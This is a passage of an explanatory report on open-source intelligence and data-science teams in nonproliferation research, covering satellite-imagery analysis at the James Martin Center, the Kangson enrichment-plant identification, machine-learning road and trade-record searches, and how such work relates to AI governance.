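# Open-source intelligence and data-science teams in nonproliferation research, and their part in AI governance

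## Open-source analysis of weapons programs, and how to tell whether it led to AI governance work

Nonproliferation is the effort to stop nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from spreading to more states or groups. Governments and treaty bodies do most of this work. Diplomats negotiate limits, and the International Atomic Energy Agency in Vienna inspects reactors and keeps count of uranium and plutonium. A small community of research centers, some at universities and some independent, also studies weapons programs, publishes findings, trains students and brings officials from rival countries together for informal talks. From the mid-2010s, a few of these centers added data teams, whose staff collect, process or model data alongside the people who write on policy and law.

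William Potter founded the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (CNS) in 1989 at what is now the Middlebury Institute in Monterey, California. CNS calls itself the largest nongovernmental organization in the United States devoted exclusively to nonproliferation research and training. The One Earth Future Foundation launched the Open Nuclear Network (ONN) in Vienna to lower the risk of nuclear war through error or misjudgment. ONN is now a program of another private foundation, PAX sapiens. ONN analysts turn satellite images and other unclassified data into assessments that decision-makers on opposite sides of a conflict can share.

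Some of these organizations, and people with the same skills, have since taken up AI governance, meaning the rules, institutions, tests and monitoring that steer how people develop and use AI. The technical teams may have led to the AI work in some cases but not in others, and telling these cases apart requires some knowledge of what the teams do.

### How satellite images left government hands

Satellite reconnaissance began as a state secret. Pabian (2015), in *Commercial Satellite Imagery as an Evolving Open-Source Verification Technology*, reports that the resolution of the American CORONA satellites improved from 12 meters in the early 1960s to 1.5 meters in 1972. Resolution is the width on the ground that one pixel covers, so a smaller figure means finer detail. The public got its first images from orbit in 1972 through Landsat, a US civilian program whose 80-meter pixels could each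 cover a whole reactor building. The French SPOT-1 satellite improved publicly available resolution to 10 meters in 1986, in time for outsiders to examine the wrecked reactor at Chernobyl.

The Carnegie Endowment (1999), a Washington think tank, expected one-meter commercial satellite images to let any buyer tell a truck from a tank. Ikonos, the first commercial satellite to take such images, reached orbit that year. Pabian recounts that by 2015 the sharpest commercial images had 31-centimeter pixels, Google Earth offered a large archive for free, and one phone application sold a square kilometer of archived imagery for $10. In 1990, Pabian adds, researchers had assumed that commercial images would never get finer than one meter and that few could afford them. Moric (2022), in *Capabilities of Commercial Satellite Earth Observation Systems and Applications for Nuclear Verification*, counted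 300 satellite systems with publicly available images at 5 meters or better. Several companies now offer images at 25 centimeters or better, according to Korda (2026), in *Eyes in the Sky*.

Cheap images made independent analysis possible, and the Iraq war helps explain why people wanted it. In an article that the Pulitzer Center carried, the CNS analyst Jeffrey Lewis recalled that before the war "only U.S. intel got to have an opinion" on matters such as the size of a foreign arsenal, and that the Bush administration had then misled the public about Iraq. He wanted to do the same kind of analysis for the public record.

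Open-source analysis can come very close to the true figure. Korda reports that Hans Kristensen and Robert Norris had estimated the US warhead stockpile at 5,100 when the government declassified the real number, 5,113, in 2010. They made the estimate without secret documents or a security clearance. One accurate estimate does not establish an error rate, however, and Kristensen's counts rely on budget papers and treaty data as well as pictures.

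### Public analysis and government intelligence

Open-source intelligence, or OSINT, is the analysis of information that anyone can lawfully obtain, such as commercial satellite images, trade records, photographs, and official statements. Its great advantage is that people can share it. Melissa Hanham, in a chapter of the Carnegie Endowment's *New Approaches to Verifying and Monitoring North Korea's Nuclear Arsenal* (2021), points out that a government can show an adversary such evidence without revealing its spies or its own satellites.

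The name "open-source intelligence" (OSINT) is a little misleading. Ashdown (2022), in *Public Open Source Analysis and Intelligence*, defines intelligence as sensemaking that supports a decision maker, and argues that much of what is called OSINT is closer to journalism or scholarship. A government agency works in secret, but officials set the question, a known user receives the answer, and elected representatives can in principle hold the agency to account. Public analysts work in the open, mostly choose their own subjects, publish to everyone and answer to no one in particular, and often nobody can say who used their results or for what. A report on a reactor may therefore get worldwide press coverage without influencing any decision.

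### What an image can show

A 12-meter truck is four pixels long in an image at 3-meter resolution and forty pixels long at 30 centimeters. The finer image has a hundred pixels in the area covered by one coarse pixel. Korda notes that at one meter, an analyst can spot an aircraft on a runway but can't name its type. At about 30 centimeters, according to Pabian, a sedan looks different from a station wagon.

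Revisit time is the interval between chances to photograph a place. For Ikonos, it was 2.9 days at one-meter resolution and a latitude of 40 degrees, according to the Federation of American Scientists, a Washington research group. Moric simulated all 300 systems as a single fleet. According to lecture slides from the ICTP, a physics institute in Trieste, the fleet's average revisit time in the northern hemisphere at 5-meter resolution was under six hours for cameras and under two for radar. These figures are a best case, since no customer controls every company's satellites at once.

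*Emerging Satellites for Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Verification* (Patton, Lewis and colleagues, 2016) describes the choice between spending on a few large satellites with pixels under half a meter and spending on swarms of cheap small ones, which have pixels of 0.8 to 5 meters but can photograph a site more often. Analysts use the coarse images to notice a change and the sharp ones to identify it. The timing of images can matter as much as their sharpness. In the spring of 2014, two companies photographed North Korea's nuclear test site 59 minutes apart. Pabian compared the pictures and found dark vehicles first at one tunnel entrance and then at another a kilometer away, which suggested an official inspection tour.

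These are all electro-optical images, made from reflected sunlight, so they can't show the ground through clouds or in darkness. Radar satellites send out their own pulses and record the echoes, so they work at night and through cloud. An analyst can overlay two radar images of the same place to detect disturbances too slight for the eye to see, such as those made by heavy vehicles driving along a dirt road. Heat sensors are useful despite their low resolution. In one case from Pabian's report, a Landsat heat image with 100-meter resolution showed a warm spot at the corner of North Korea's uranium enrichment plant at Yongbyon. Sharper optical images of that corner then showed two banks of cooling units.

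Hanham rates mines, ore mills, reactors and test sites as easier to study from open sources. Uranium enrichment, plutonium separation and warhead storage are hard to study because little apart from traffic is visible from above.

### The analyst's steps, on an invented site

Suppose a country's state television shows a minister opening a "pump factory" in a dry valley, and an analyst doubts that it makes pumps. The analyst first has to turn that doubt into a question that images could answer, such as "Is this plant processing uranium ore, and has it started?" Images can't answer "Is this country building a bomb?" because a picture of a roof doesn't show what a government intends.

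The broadcast doesn't give a location, but it shows a notched ridge behind the minister and a bridge with four piers across the river. Geological surveys list two uranium deposits. The analyst searches the valleys near both deposits in Google Earth, tilting the view until the ridge matches the footage, and finds one valley that also has the bridge.

The next step is to compare dated images. The earliest shows bare ground, and the next shows foundations. An image from a year later shows a row of large round tanks, like those mills use to settle crushed rock out of liquid, and a pale heap of waste beside them. The heap has doubled in area by the last image. Analysts can calculate the main building's height from the length of its shadow and the angle of the sun. Pabian calls features such as the tanks, waste heap, ore deliveries and chemical stores signatures. Together they identify an ore mill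 and distinguish it from a pump factory, which needs none of them.

But copper mills can look much the same, so the analyst turns to other kinds of evidence. Customs records show large purchases of acid, which fits both copper and uranium. A job notice in the nearest town is for a radiation safety officer, which fits only uranium well. Several weak sources together can make a strong case. Thomas MacDonald, in the same Carnegie Endowment volume as Hanham, calculates that a party cheating on an arms agreement with a 50 percent chance of evading each of three monitors has a one in eight chance of evading them all (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5). This holds only if the sources are independent, so three news stories based on the same photograph count as one source.

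The last step is to state confidence. Pabian's scale runs from "suspect" (low) through "possible" to "probable", and he warns that readers take a finding without any such word as certain. Here an honest analyst would write "probable ore mill, possibly for uranium" and state what the images cannot settle. The Open Nuclear Network's *Strengthening Nuclear Test Ban Monitoring and Verification* reports that its studies of four nuclear test sites found no sign of imminent test preparations but could not exclude very small experiments. Such caution helps avoid errors like those Pabian lists, which include a Syrian "centrifuge plant" that turned out to be a cotton mill, an Iranian "reactor" that was a round hotel under construction, and a magazine's "Indian nuclear test site" that was a livestock pen.

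### Where machine learning comes in

One person can watch one valley, but watching every valley in a country, or reading every customs record, takes software. Most of the relevant software uses machine learning, in which a program learns a rule from examples instead of following one that a person wrote. To make a classifier, a program that sorts items into categories, people might label a few thousand images "reactor running" or "reactor idle". The program adjusts its internal numbers until its answers match the labels, and its makers then test it on images that weren't used in training. If most of the "running" images were taken in winter, the classifier may have learned to detect snow instead of a running reactor.

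A classifier's precision is the share of its flagged items that are real targets, and its recall is the share of real targets that it flags. If 20 of 10,000 image tiles show a hidden site and a program flags 50 tiles, 15 of them correctly, its recall is 75 percent and its precision is 30 percent. An analyst must discard 35 false alarms to find 15 sites and will still miss five. A single accuracy figure is nearly useless when targets are this rare. The program classifies about 99.6 percent of all tiles correctly, but one that never flagged anything would score 99.8 percent.

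### Three meanings of "AI work"

At a nonproliferation center, "AI work" may mean using AI as a research tool. Sandia (2018), a US national laboratory, planned to use machine learning to sift news reports and help decide where to point satellites. A project like that has no bearing on how AI should be developed.

It may also mean studying how AI affects weapons risks. Stephen Herzog of CNS won a 2025 best-paper award from the Society for Risk Analysis for research on AI and nuclear proliferation. The weapon is still the subject of such research, and AI is one more factor that could make it easier or harder to get.

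AI governance differs from both weapons research and the use of AI tools because it acts on AI models or the companies that make them. A red team, a group that probes a model for dangerous abilities on behalf of its developer or a regulator, does governance work when its findings can delay a release. Monitoring the industry also counts, as with the database of AI data centers that the research group Epoch AI maintains. Weapons research can overlap with governance. A chemist who grades a chatbot's answers about nerve agents is studying a weapons risk, and also takes part in governance once a developer acts on the grades. Tool use is much easier to distinguish from governance, since a center can run classifiers constantly without doing any work on AI governance.

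### People, method and use

If a data team led to governance work, something must have passed from one to the other. The obvious link is staff who did both, which author lists and staff pages can establish. But this link is easy to overrate. Ashdown observes that analysts move back and forth between government, companies and civil society, so familiar names will turn up in new places whether or not the data team led to the governance work. It also matters what the staff did there, since an imagery analyst can contribute a policy chapter without using imagery analysis.

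A method link requires that weapons analysis and AI governance work use the same technique. For example, dating the stages of construction from a series of satellite images would work almost unchanged for a data center instead of a centrifuge hall. A shared technique is weak evidence on its own, however, because businesses also buy satellite images, for instance to count the cars in a competitor's parking lot, so AI governance researchers could have learned the technique elsewhere. Establishing the link also requires a citation, shared code, or a person who brought the technique from one field to the other.

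The use link is present if an AI developer, a government or an AI research body, in the role of Ashdown's decision maker, relied on the result. Good evidence includes a safety document that cites a test as grounds for a release decision, or a regulation that adopts a proposed rule. Headlines and downloads are not good evidence. Use shows that the AI work mattered, but not where it came from, so a project with a strong use link and neither of the other links provides no evidence that the data team contributed.

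None of this matters much if the analysis is poor. In *Raising standards*, Puccioni and Ashdown describe growing concern among imagery analysts that their field lacks professional standards, and warn that less reputable sources often lack training and peer review. Work is more credible when its method is published, because others can repeat the steps. Outside checking is better evidence, as when US Strategic Command confirmed the missile silos that open-source researchers had found in China in 2021. Checking before publication is more useful than checking after because, as Ashdown notes, corrections attract less attention than the original claim. Use by others also counts towards credibility, but less than a published method or outside checking, because people sometimes rely on bad analysis.

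### Rival explanations

Weapons expertise alone may explain the AI work. The Federation of American Scientists' *Training the next generation of nuclear analysts* calls open-source nuclear analysis "as much art as science" and says that competence can take years, because analysts have to know nuclear policy and operations and be able to tell a nuclear storage site from an ordinary one. Someone with that knowledge can judge whether a chatbot's advice would help a bomb-maker, even if they have never worked with satellite images. If so, AI companies should have sent the same invitations to centers with no data team, and the people who accepted should be mostly weapons specialists.

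Convening power is another possible explanation for the AI governance work. An old and respected center can bring together officials, scientists and company staff, and ONN has an advisory council of former senior military and foreign-policy officials for much the same purpose. A conference that produces a set of principles depends far more on who attends than on the organizers' ability to train a classifier.

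The hardest alternative explanation to rule out is that a researcher retrained independently. Someone who leaves a center, learns machine learning elsewhere and joins an AI organization appears to connect the two, even though the center supplied little beyond a first job. Korda says that most nongovernmental open-source experts, Korda included, taught themselves their tools, so even inside a center the skill may have belonged to the person rather than the team. The order of events helps distinguish these cases. A researcher's career is evidence for the data team's influence if they did technical work at the center and then recognizably similar work on AI, and evidence against it if they learned the skill after leaving.

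## The satellite imagery team at the James Martin Center

The imagery team at CNS developed within the center's East Asia Nonproliferation Program, which Jeffrey Lewis directed. Lewis came from policy work. He had been a desk officer in the Pentagon's policy office, had run nuclear programs at Harvard and the New America Foundation, and had founded the blog Arms Control Wonk. In KSJD's *How Most Anyone Can Find Photos Of Secret Government Sites* (2014), he argued that anyone persistent could learn to do much of what people imagine takes spies or special skills.

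### Weapons specialists who learned to use sensors

Melissa Hanham, a senior research associate, proposed and led the team's best-known project, an image-annotation website called Geo4Nonpro. She had worked for the International Crisis Group in Seoul and Beijing, and she later left for the Open Nuclear Network. Catherine Dill, also a senior research associate, had analyzed radiological and nuclear threats for the consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton. David Schmerler specialized in matching North Korean photographs to places on a map. Dill and Schmerler had both graduated from the Middlebury Institute's master's program in nonproliferation. Grace Liu, a research associate and former military intelligence officer, translated Korean and Chinese sources.

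Data science was scarce on the team. *Geo4Nonpro 2.0* (Hanham, Lewis and colleagues, 2018) includes biographies of eight of its nine authors, and only one mentions computer science. It belongs to Octave Lepinard, a Middlebury undergraduate who was a research assistant at CNS in the summer of 2018.

The staff learned much of what they knew about newer sensors from companies. In September 2017, two Airbus specialists spent three days in Monterey explaining how radar pulses bounce off objects. The same month, Hanham, Dill and Schmerler flew to Colorado for a course at Harris Geospatial, which makes image-processing software. The course covered hyperspectral images, which record many narrow bands of light so that analysts can tell surface materials apart. A year later, Hanham and colleagues still described radar data as new to most open-source researchers, including their own staff.

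Planet, a San Francisco firm with a large fleet of small satellites, gave the team frequent images at moderate resolution, and Airbus provided radar images under a 2017 agreement to share data and insight. Airbus decided case by case whether to point its satellite where CNS asked, and export controls held up radar images of Russian missile shelters in Kaliningrad, so the team could describe them but not publish them. The Skoll Foundation supported Geo4Nonpro, the MacArthur Foundation paid for a collection of images of uranium mines, and the Ploughshares Fund gave Hanham a personal grant in 2018.

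Three-dimensional modeling depended less on suppliers. If an analyst knows the size of one object in a photograph, they can build a digital model of the room and measure everything else in it. Defense One's *Today, Everyone's a Nuclear Spy* reports that Schmerler used objects in a room to measure North Korea's first publicly displayed nuclear device and to find the building where Kim Jong Un had posed with it. The next North Korean photograph of a warhead was taken in an otherwise empty room, though nobody outside the country knows whether Schmerler's work was the reason.

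The team also used models to disprove claims. In 2015 an Iranian opposition group claimed that a company called Maritan was hiding a nuclear facility under its Tehran office. Within a week, Lewis's team had modeled the alleged space and found it too small for the machinery. Satellite images showed no construction in the relevant years, and the group's photograph of a lead door came from a commercial website. The team also found someone who had visited the office, and learned that foreign contractors came and went regularly.

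The team relied on Planet for images of events in progress. These were coarser than the images on Google Earth, but Google's could be months old. After unconfirmed reports of a North Korean rocket engine test in October 2017, Lewis and Schmerler went through several days of Planet images of a known test stand. They added near-infrared light, which distinguishes living plants from dead ones, and found signs of heat and force pointing away from the stand, according to Anchorage Daily News' *With technology, these researchers are figuring out North Korea's nuclear secrets* (2017).

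### Geo4Nonpro

Hanham, Lewis and Dill wanted to know whether a crowd could read such images as well as their own staff. They launched Geo4Nonpro in April 2016 at a State Department event at Stanford. *Announcing Geo4Nonpro!* (Hanham, 2016) describes a plan for a "curated" crowd that would include rocket scientists, architects and hydrologists as well as policy experts. A separate group at CNS would analyze the same sites so that the project could compare the two. CNS invited 526 experts, and 237 joined.

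Each task, which CNS called a campaign, covered one place, such as North Korea's nuclear test site or a Chinese missile range. Staff chose the place, obtained images from several dates and loaded them onto a map as layers. A volunteer applied by email, and a staff member checked the application. Once logged in, the volunteer could display two layers at a time and fade one into the other to see what had changed. The volunteer could also click on the map to drop a pin with a short text, such as "security entrance", and an optional link. Everyone else could see the pin. Users couldn't attach photographs or reply to one another's pins.

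The first version was cheap and awkward. Users needed separate logins for the site and the images, and the server failed unpredictably. CNS hired Harris Geospatial to rebuild the site, and version 2.0 opened on June 16, 2018. It had a single login, simpler controls, and images from Planet and Airbus alongside the ordinary optical ones.

Few users contributed, even with better software. Hanham and colleagues report only a handful of pins on the Hamhung campaign, which covered North Korean factories and a test stand for solid-fuel missiles. They blame the coarse near-infrared images, which few users knew how to read, and the launch of a more exciting campaign the next day. A Wall Street Journal article about the site also didn't link to Geo4Nonpro. A single user who claimed to be a high school student placed nearly 30 pins on images of one Syrian chemical-weapons facility, and a second Syrian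 facility got only one pin. No outside expert had annotated the radar image of the North Korean test site by the time the report came out.

The best result came from Shahrud, an Iranian missile-testing facility. CNS posted images of one small part of it, and a new user soon marked fresh scorching on the ground at a suspected engine test stand. Hanham and colleagues concluded that a tightly cropped image directs the crowd to what matters. Cropping also makes the crowd's job easier, because someone at CNS has already chosen the area likely to be of interest. Hanham and colleagues also saw that missile sites drew more pins than places with less obvious features, and that news coverage brought visitors to the website.

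The 2018 report describes what users pinned but doesn't compare their results with those of CNS's own analysts, so it doesn't answer the project's original question. *Power of the People*, a paper on crowdsourcing for nuclear inspections that cites Geo4Nonpro, raises the same difficulty, crediting crowds with variety, volume and speed but questioning whether their work is valid. Geo4Nonpro closed in 2020. It had given CNS a good way to publish images and teach people to read them, but there is little evidence that the crowd found much that the staff would have missed.

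### How the team found Kangson

A more exciting campaign, on a walled compound near Pyongyang called Kangson, had overshadowed the work on Hamhung. In 2010, North Korea had shown visiting Americans one uranium enrichment plant, at its Yongbyon nuclear complex. Enrichment raises the share of the uranium-235 isotope, usually by spinning uranium gas in thousands of centrifuges, and highly enriched uranium can fuel a bomb. Analysts had long suspected that North Korea had other enrichment plants.

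In May 2018, the Washington Post reported that a second plant existed, and in June, press reports revealed that US intelligence called it Kangson. The Diplomat's *Revealing Kangson, North Korea's First Covert Uranium Enrichment Site* (2018) describes how Lewis's team used the name to search for the plant. Kangson was a colonial-era name for Chollima, a steel town, which narrowed the search from the whole country to one district. The team then reviewed propaganda footage of the country's leaders touring plants in the area and found that only one large facility never appeared.

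The analysts also looked for a set of features, which Liu described to Oscar in *Remote Sensing Sleuths Suss Out WMDs*, a post on the blog of the software business that had rebuilt Geo4Nonpro. The features were a secured perimeter, only one or two vehicle entrances with checkpoints, better apartment blocks than the neighbors had, and monuments of the kind that mark a leader's visit. These narrowed the search to two candidates, then one. Older images showed that the site was farmland in 2001 and that its main hall, about 50 by 110 meters, was under construction by April 2002. In eight winter images from 2017 and 2018, snow covered the surrounding roofs but not the hall's, so something inside was producing heat.

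The search relied on eyesight, elimination and knowledge of North Korea. The crowd played no part in finding the site, because Geo4Nonpro released the images only when The Diplomat published its article. Visitors added pins afterwards, although heavy traffic prevented this for a couple of days.

The Diplomat also asked a US government source, who confirmed that the compound was the one US intelligence called Kangson. This was good evidence that the team had found the right building, but weaker evidence of what the building did, because the public could not check the intelligence behind the label. Lewis told The Diplomat that "we can't say whether it is, or is not, an enrichment plant". He called it a suitable building with several consistent features and no obvious inconsistencies. The headline was much more certain than Lewis. Hanham told Oscar that Kangson was perhaps the biggest find in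 the history of open-source research.

### How firm the identification is now

Other analysts objected within weeks. *Much Ado About Kangson* (2018), published by 38 North, a website that specializes in North Korea, argued that the location suggested some other purpose. 38 North's *New Evidence Suggests Kangson Is Not a Uranium Enrichment Plant* (2020) made a fuller case and proposed that the hall was a workshop making centrifuge parts. Monuments and fences are common at important North Korean factories, and melted snow shows only that a building is warm. The compound seemed to lack the air conditioning units visible at Yongbyon and at Kahuta, the Pakistani plant that used the same type of centrifuge. An enrichment plant of that size should have received or sent 40 to 60 cylinders of uranium gas a year, but governments watching the site had reported none to a UN panel.

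One objection was that windows visible during construction suggested the building had two floors. Centrifuges usually stand on concrete pads that would be too heavy for an upper floor, and engineers would be reluctant to put such delicate machines on the floor below.

The IAEA watched through satellite images as North Korea added an annex to the main hall between February and early April 2024. The IAEA's *Application of Safeguards in the Democratic People's Republic of Korea* (2024), dated that August, still referred only to a "Kangson complex" that shared features with the Yongbyon plant, and said that without access the agency could not confirm what went on at any of the locations it described. Two and a half weeks later, North Korean state media published photographs of Kim Jong Un among centrifuges at an unnamed plant. In the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *North Korea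 appears to confirm existence of second uranium enrichment plant* (2024), Sam Lair of the center's Open Source Team reported that the walls in one photograph lined up well with the new annex.

That match combined photographs of centrifuges at an undisclosed location with separately produced images of a site's exterior. Daily NK's *Kangson conundrum* found experts still divided over whether Kim had visited Kangson, Yongbyon or a third site. But in June 2025 the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, referred without qualification to "the Kangson enrichment plant". Lewis and Lair (2025) were more cautious in *A New Enrichment Plant at Yongbyon*, writing that the photographs showed "what we assess" to be Kangson.

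Evidence from Yongbyon later weakened the objection about floors. Grossi had compared Kangson to a new building there, and Kim toured what the IAEA takes to be the same building in June 2026. According to Asharq Al-Awsat's *North Korea Builds New Yongbyon Uranium Enrichment Facility, IAEA Says* (2026), the photographs indicate centrifuges on both its upper and lower floors, so North Korean engineers were evidently willing to do what the 2020 critique had thought unlikely. The IAEA also reported signs that the Kangson annex had begun operating in January 2026.

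Kangson is therefore very probably an enrichment plant, and the IAEA treats it as one. The identification still rests on satellite images and on photographs that North Korea chose to release, because IAEA inspectors have not been in the country since 2009. Kangson's output is much less certain. In 2018 a US intelligence source told The Diplomat that it was twice that of Yongbyon. Lewis and Lair estimate the original Kangson hall's output at 73 kilograms of highly enriched uranium a year, compared with 86 for the two Yongbyon halls that existed then. Their scenarios for the whole country, including the new building, range from 305 to 330 kilograms a year. The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *New enrichment facility in North Korea* (2026) cites an estimate of about 375 kilograms from VERTIC, a London research group.

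### Looking where nobody has given a name

The team started its search for Kangson with a place name. The site's location surprised them because other known nuclear sites were generally far from the capital. Dill, Laboon and colleagues (2020) write in *Wollo-ri Nuclear Facility* that the discovery made them reassess what they thought they knew about the country's nuclear facilities. An analyst who doesn't know which district to search needs coarse images of large areas, and software to find changes in them that are hard to see by eye.

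In 2013, an analyst writing for the defense publisher Jane's identified a missile base near Dawadmi, Saudi Arabia. CNS gave the site low priority and looked at it only when new free images appeared on Google Earth. In 2018 the team noticed major construction, had Planet take a sharper picture, and concluded that the Saudis were building a ballistic missile factory with Chinese help. US officials confirmed in late 2019 that American intelligence agreed.

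In Trajectory's *Land Use for Nonproliferation Applications*, CNS analysts re-examined free Landsat images with 30-meter pixels to see whether they could have detected new construction sooner. A commercial change-detection program compared an image from April 2013 with one from November 2014 and flagged only shadows. The analysts then tried ENVI, an image-processing package from Harris, by then part of L3Harris. Without needing labeled examples, ENVI sorted the pixels of the 2013 image into 30 groups according to how they reflected different wavelengths of light. The analysts found that group 30 contained most of the buildings and some disturbed earth. When they ran the same analysis on the 2014 image, that group covered a much larger area, and the growth roughly matched the new construction.

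The evidence was there four years before anyone at CNS noticed it. But when the analysts ran this test, they already knew where to look and what had been built. They don't report how often the method would raise a false alarm at other desert sites, and that rate would determine whether anyone could use it to watch hundreds of places at once.

### The road-data search

In its most ambitious use of machine learning, the team tried to search all of North Korea for hidden missile production sites. CNS worked with Planet and with OmniSci, a company that sold a database for exploring very large maps. They started from CNS's observation that such sites often lie at the ends of new mountain roads.

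Planet handled the first step, finding new roads. According to Planet's *Technical Specification*, which describes the current version of the product, the company trained a neural network on about 10,000 satellite images in which every pixel was labeled "road", "building" or "other". The network estimates how likely each pixel in a new image is to be road. The system combines the images from a week or a month, predicts each pixel's value from its history, and flags a change when the new value is far from the prediction. The data CNS used came monthly, at 5-meter resolution.

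New roads also lead to farms, quarries and villages, so in the second step the partners added three terrain measures to the road data: elevation, steepness and topographic position. Topographic position shows whether a spot is higher or lower than the land around it, which distinguishes a valley floor from a ridge.

Analysts then looked up these values at the known sites and used them to define what a likely site looks like. For example, if the known sites all lay in narrow valleys between 200 and 600 meters above sea level, an analyst might discard every new road outside those limits. OmniSci's database ran on graphics processors, which made it fast enough for people to explore the whole map interactively. OmniSci calls this a "human in the loop" process. Finally, the analysts applied their chosen settings to the entire country.

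They identified hundreds of potential sites, which CNS planned to explore and then monitor. OmniSci does not say how many proved real. Fewer than 20 sites were already known, so it is far more likely that most of the candidates were false alarms than that North Korea had many times more sites than anyone had found. The list could still be useful, because it narrowed the search from a whole country to a few hundred places, which is a feasible number to check.

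The road data also limited what the search could find, because no terrain setting could recover a site at the end of a road that the system had missed. In Planet's tests on single images, 77 percent of the pixels that the network marked as road were actually road (its precision), and it found 68 percent of all road pixels (its recall). Combining many images improves on this, and Planet's staff judged 94 percent of a sample of flagged changes to be real. They could not measure how many changes the system missed because they had no independent record of every new road or building.

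### Why fewer than 20 examples are too few

The partners had too few known sites to reliably train or test a classifier that could have replaced the hand-set limits.

Suppose there are 20 sites and the makers set five aside for testing, leaving 15 for the program to learn from. An image-recognition network has millions of adjustable numbers, so it can fit 15 examples perfectly by relying on coincidences, such as most of the sites being in one province. Five test sites are too few to reveal this reliably. A program that finds only 60 percent of sites on average has about an 8 percent chance (0.6⁵) of finding all five, which would lead its makers to think it was perfect.

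With targets this rare, even a good program would raise many false alarms. To reduce these, its developers would need many examples of places known to be empty, but an unexamined valley might contain the kind of site they are looking for. The known sites are also a skewed sample because they are the ones somebody managed to find, so a program trained on them would learn to recognize badly hidden sites.

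Roads don't have these problems because they are so common. Planet could take labels for 10,000 images from Microsoft's open data and hold back a fifth of the images for testing. The road search used machine learning for roads and human judgment for the rare object. This was sensible, but limits set by hand can also fit accidental features of the known sites, and with so few examples, those errors are just as hard to measure.

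### The Chinese silo fields

The biggest open-source find of the following years was made without such a system. Korda traces it to a short Chinese state television video of a military exercise. Hans Kristensen used the video to locate a missile training area of about 1,000 square kilometers, where new silos were under construction beneath inflatable domes like those that cover tennis courts in winter. The domes kept out the weather and hid the silos from satellites, but they were easy to recognize because nothing else in the desert looked like them.

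Within about a month in the summer of 2021, researchers who knew what the domes looked like found three more fields in northern China, with room for 320 silos. Decker Eveleth, who worked with Lewis in Monterey, found the one near Yumen, and Korda found another near Hami. In Korda's account, people rather than software recognized the domes. Software let analysts use an ordinary computer to page through images of the deserts that companies such as Planet had taken on different dates.

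Before Kristensen watched the video, nobody had a reason to label domes. Once researchers had located the first hundred or so, they had enough examples to train a classifier, which might have found domes faster.

### What CNS built and what companies supplied

Companies supplied the trained models and algorithms for the imagery projects. Planet built the road detector, OmniSci built the database, and L3Harris built the program that sorted the Dawadmi pixels. The early radar work also relied on a company. After North Korea's nuclear test in September 2017, Airbus pointed its satellite at the test site, and CNS and Airbus staff found that about 85 acres of the mountain had sunk several meters. When North Korea blew up the site's tunnels the next year, Airbus developers processed the images that showed the damage.

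It is less clear who did what in the road search. One OmniSci notice uses "we" for the people who combined the data and chose the method, while OmniSci's notice for an online summit credits CNS with both. Either way, the staff were choosing settings in a finished product and did not write or train its machine-learning component.

CNS considered training its own model. Geo4Nonpro's pins were in effect expert labels, which could be used to train a classifier, but after the first year Hanham and colleagues judged the sample too small. In the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Geo4Nonpro Project* (2020), which looks back on all four years, the staff say only that they had been "investigating" machine-learning uses for the annotations. The center's work on text and online marketplaces was separate.

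The staff became more capable with data. In 2018 they depended on Airbus to process radar images. Physics Today's *Nuclear surveillance from space* (2022) includes an image of Yongbyon by Steven De La Fuente, a graduate research assistant at the Middlebury Institute. He combined Planet's near-infrared data with two sets of free European radar data. That takes skill in image processing, which is different from developing a machine-learning model.

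"In-house capacity" at CNS therefore meant people who could decide what to look for, get the images, analyze them with commercial software and judge the result, along with 3D modelers who could test whether a claim was physically possible. Any organization could license ENVI or Planet's road data, but it takes years to learn that North Korea puts missile sites at the ends of mountain roads, or that an enrichment plant with no cooling equipment is suspicious. Lewis, who directed the team, therefore came to his later role with the AI company Anthropic with long practice in judging technical claims about weapons but little in building the kind of system Anthropic makes.

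## Machine learning on trade records and text

CNS's imagery team relied on companies for its trained models, but two other groups built more of their own tools. A group in the United States trained models on shipping records, and one in London assembled software to read news and scientific papers. Ian Stewart, who led the London group, later joined CNS, where he worked both on AI as a research tool and on how to regulate it.

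Shipping records are useful because few countries can make everything a nuclear weapons program needs. Buyers look abroad for goods such as maraging steel, a very strong alloy used in centrifuges, and computer-controlled milling machines. These goods also have civilian uses, and weapons programs often buy them through front companies that look like ordinary importers, but the shipments still go through normal ports with the usual paperwork.

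### Starting from known buyers

*Signals in the Noise* (Arterburn, Dumbacher and Stoutland, 2021) describes a two-year pilot project that tested whether analysts could find new front companies from public trade data alone. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit that works to reduce nuclear and biological dangers, contributed nuclear expertise. The Center for Advanced Defense Studies (C4ADS), a nonprofit that investigates security problems with public data, did the data engineering and analysis.

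Researchers used bills of lading, which name the sender and recipient of each shipment. C4ADS held more than 800 million shipment records from ten providers. Most earlier nonproliferation research on trade had used national totals, which can show that a country is importing more vacuum pumps but not who is buying them.

The simplest search would pick out shipments by product code, but the codes are too broad. Versino, Cagno and colleagues (2018), in *A Visual Atlas on Strategic Trade*, found that all but a few of the international customs codes for sensitive goods also cover many harmless ones. For example, a heat exchanger can have the same code whether it is going to a reactor or a dairy.

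C4ADS therefore looked at who traded with whom. In 2019 it began with 55 Pakistani organizations that the US Commerce Department or Japan's trade ministry had named as buyers for Pakistan's nuclear program. Analysts found the foreign companies that had sold to them, and then every other company in Pakistan that had bought from the same sellers. This produced 3,080 new names from about 36,000 shipments. A shared supplier is weak evidence, since a company that makes bearings, for example, has many legitimate customers, so the analysts investigated further to judge how risky each company was. During the research, the Commerce Department put at least six companies that C4ADS had rated particularly high-risk on its Entity List, which restricts exports to suspected proliferators.

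All this took a lot of labor. In Physics Today's *New tools are proposed to prevent nuclear proliferation* (2021), Jason Arterburn of C4ADS called the process inefficient, partly because no bill of lading identifies its contents as a nuclear weapon component. Following up a lead could take other analysts from hours to years. The pilot's two machine-learning models were meant to speed up different parts of this work.

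### Known companies under other spellings

The first model dealt with inconsistent company names. In a hypothetical example from Arterburn and colleagues, the same importer appears as "Big Technology Electronics Co., Ltd." in one record and "Big Tech Electric" in another. Basic data cleaning can fix a missing "Ltd." but can't match the second name to the first, so a search for listed companies would miss the shipment recorded under the second name.

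C4ADS and NTI got the best results from a random forest, a model that takes the majority result from many decision trees, each of which classifies a record through a series of yes-or-no questions. The questions could cover the importer's address and trading partners and the shipment's contents, as well as the importer's name. If "Big Tech Electric" has the same address and three suppliers as a listed company, the forest can flag the shipment even though the names are spelled differently.

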